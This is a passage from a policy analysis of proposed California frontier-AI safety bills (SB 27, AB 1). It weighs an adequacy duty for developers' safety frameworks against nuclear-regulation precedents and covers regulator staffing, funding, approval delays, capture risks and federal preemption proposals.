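The stronger argument for judging frameworks comes from competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, told reporters that companies mostly don't follow some basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". If he is right, a developer may know that its framework is too weak but be unable to strengthen it alone without losing ground to competitors. A duty on all developers would remove much of that problem, though competition from developers outside the law's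 reach would remain.

The bills have powerful backers. Attorney General Bonta and his department are formally sponsoring both, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also welcomed the bills, though not on behalf of their employers. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, said he hoped Google would support the bills.

The early reactions to AB 1 that Mowshowitz collected include no outright opponents, but he supports the bill and his list is not a survey. He expects critics to say that the bills protect the largest companies from competition, and replies that the bills would put those companies at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to them. His reply is mostly right about existing small firms, but less convincing about a new company that grows past the threshold and has to meet rules its rivals have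 had years to adapt to.

Critics of official discretion, such as Reason Foundation, will probably object to the emergency orders too. Unlike a penalty, an emergency order takes effect before a court approves it, so a fast appeal matters more.

Even some people who like AB 1 doubt SB 27's limits. One OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, worried about measuring by fractions of computing power. A fraction is easy to state but is a poor measure of danger. A developer could meet a cap by labelling more of its work as safety research, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

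### Staff and money

Enforcing an adequacy duty requires people who can read a safety case and find what is missing. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, has roughly 700 staff for about 35 licensed sites, or 20 per site, although some of them work on security, transport and new reactor designs. It costs roughly £100 million a year and recovers nearly all of that from the industry. The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but the office also handles AI policy, research and innovation. Its funding comes from the EU budget rather than from industry.

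Cal OES is a large agency, but its size doesn't show how many people it could assign to reading AI frameworks. No headcount appears to be public for its frontier AI work or for New York's new office, which cannot enforce its law until January 2027. New York's office at least has steady funding, because developers pay for it. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Such a center could employ specialists who don't fit easily into a disaster agency.

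Money should be the easier part. If California hired 150 specialists at a yearly cost of $400,000 each, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $60 million a year. Six developers sharing it equally would each pay $10 million, which is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but a tenth of the research budget of a developer that had only just reached AB 1's threshold. The fee should therefore rise with a developer's size.

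Hiring would be much harder. The later moves of three people who worked on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues are a small example. Michael Chen, a co-author, has gone to Cal OES, which is encouraging for California, but Cuéllar, another co-author, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has gone to OpenAI. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

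Other governments will want the same people. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. If these governments all create audit duties within the same two or three years, many of the first auditors will be inexperienced, and a developer's lawyers may know more about the model than the auditor checking it.

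A state could therefore phase in the duty. It might start with cybersecurity, where other industries already have experienced staff, and add dangerous capabilities as it hired people able to judge them. Some of the worst risks would fall outside the duty at first, but officials who cannot tell a good biological threshold from a bad one would provide little protection, and their approval might make a bad threshold seem credible.

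### Is there enough good practice to judge by?

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can compare a new cooling pump with decades of practice, but nobody has comparable experience with AI safeguards. Developers disagree about basic matters, such as whether a company should test a model for manipulation before release or monitor it afterwards. An official judging whether a framework is adequate might therefore only be choosing between two companies' opinions.

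*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific AI regulation should be. A government can require something general, such as that AI systems be safe and secure, or something specific, such as that developers test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules give more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would achieve its aim.

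Schuett and his co-authors recommend starting with high-level principles, closely overseeing how developers comply with them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. The regime should probably become more specific as safety practices become established. An adequacy duty fits the first stage well because its wording can stay the same while the guidance on how to meet it changes.

Their advice also exposes a weakness in the "trust but verify" defence of SB 53. The need for better evidence is a good reason not to write detailed rules yet, but oversight under a general principle is one way to get that evidence. An inspector who asks five developers to justify their different thresholds will learn more about thresholds than an agency that files the developers' summaries.

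Good practice is also more settled in some areas, such as security, than in others. Banking and defence already use encryption, access checks and separation of duties, and the EU Code lists many such measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the result. The minimum safety measures could come from the industry's own commitments, and a state could do the same. The main danger is that a standard based on industry practice will include the industry's shared mistakes, such as the walruses that appeared in four oil companies' spill plans. The clause above therefore requires the regulator to take good practice into account but does not make following it a complete defence.

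### Speed, delay and cost

A reactor may run for 40 years or more, but a developer can replace its best model within months. ONR typically allows about three months to decide on a major change. If a regulator took that long over every new model, a developer could finish its next model before the regulator had decided on the last, and developers could reasonably object to the delay.

The clause avoids part of this problem because the regulator would approve arrangements that apply to many models, rather than approve each release. If Alder had an approved threshold of 10 points and a new model added 4, Alder could release it without waiting for approval. A hold point would apply only when a model crossed a threshold, much as ONR lets operators make low-category changes without its involvement. Alder could also submit its planned safeguards while the model was still in training.

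The reply is weaker when a model develops an ability that nobody planned for. The approved arrangements may then be inadequate, and a careful regulator will need time to understand the model. Some of these delays will prove unnecessary. Legislators have to choose between accepting them and letting the developer, which wants to release the model, make the decision alone.

Costs could also keep rising, as the Fingleton taskforce found in British nuclear power, where licensees facing little competition tended to accept a regulator's suggestions. AI developers compete fiercely, so they may resist expensive suggestions that a nuclear licensee would accept. But each week of delay also loses them sales, so they may agree to almost any safeguard that gets a model released sooner.

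The law could limit this by giving the regulator a deadline for each decision and making it explain in writing why a safeguard is worth its cost. It could also use an ordinary test of reasonableness instead of Britain's "grossly disproportionate" test. But nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with any precision, so costs and benefits would often look close, and a neutral test would often let developers do less.

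### Relying on the companies' knowledge

Developers know more about their models than any official will. A regulator may need the company it is judging to explain how a test works, and may come to see the risks as the company does. The Nimrod safety case failed partly because everyone assumed that someone better informed had checked it.

An adequacy duty reduces the regulator's disadvantage by making the developer prove that its safety case is adequate. An inspector who doesn't know how to train a frontier model can still ask why the safety margin is 5 points when earlier tests were wrong by 10. If the developer has no good answer, the safety case is inadequate, and the inspector doesn't have to calculate the right margin. Under SB 53, by contrast, the burden of proof is on the Attorney General.

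Embedded evaluators would learn much more than visiting inspectors, but they might also become friendly with the people they were evaluating and hope to work for them later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors permanently at American power plants, limits how long each one can stay at the same plant. California could do the same and also restrict how soon an evaluator may join a developer. The hiring restriction would protect independence but deter some of the best candidates, who could earn far more at the developer.

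### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, Congress could override, or preempt, state AI safety laws, including any adequacy duty added to them. It could do so by passing a valid federal law that conflicts with them or by forbidding states to regulate the subject at all. The existing executive order against burdensome state AI laws is weaker, because a president can tell agencies to challenge a state statute but cannot cancel it.

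In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte also sponsors the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, which is meant to provide federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment.

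A Senate draft is closer to an adequacy duty than any state law now in force. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by mid-September. They were still discussing how much power the government should have, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

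Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between state laws to continue but considers a federal standard and tougher oversight possible.

For adequacy, the content of a federal law matters more than whether it preempts the states. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts following the same pattern, and reports that a possible federal bill is drawing on these elements. If Congress enacted only those elements and barred the states from adding to them, California could not pass the model clause or much of AB 1, and developers nationwide would have to follow a framework without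 having to make it adequate. If Congress enacted something like the Senate draft, the states would lose the power to act, but a federal official could stop Birch from releasing its model. Congress could also set a national minimum and let the states require more.
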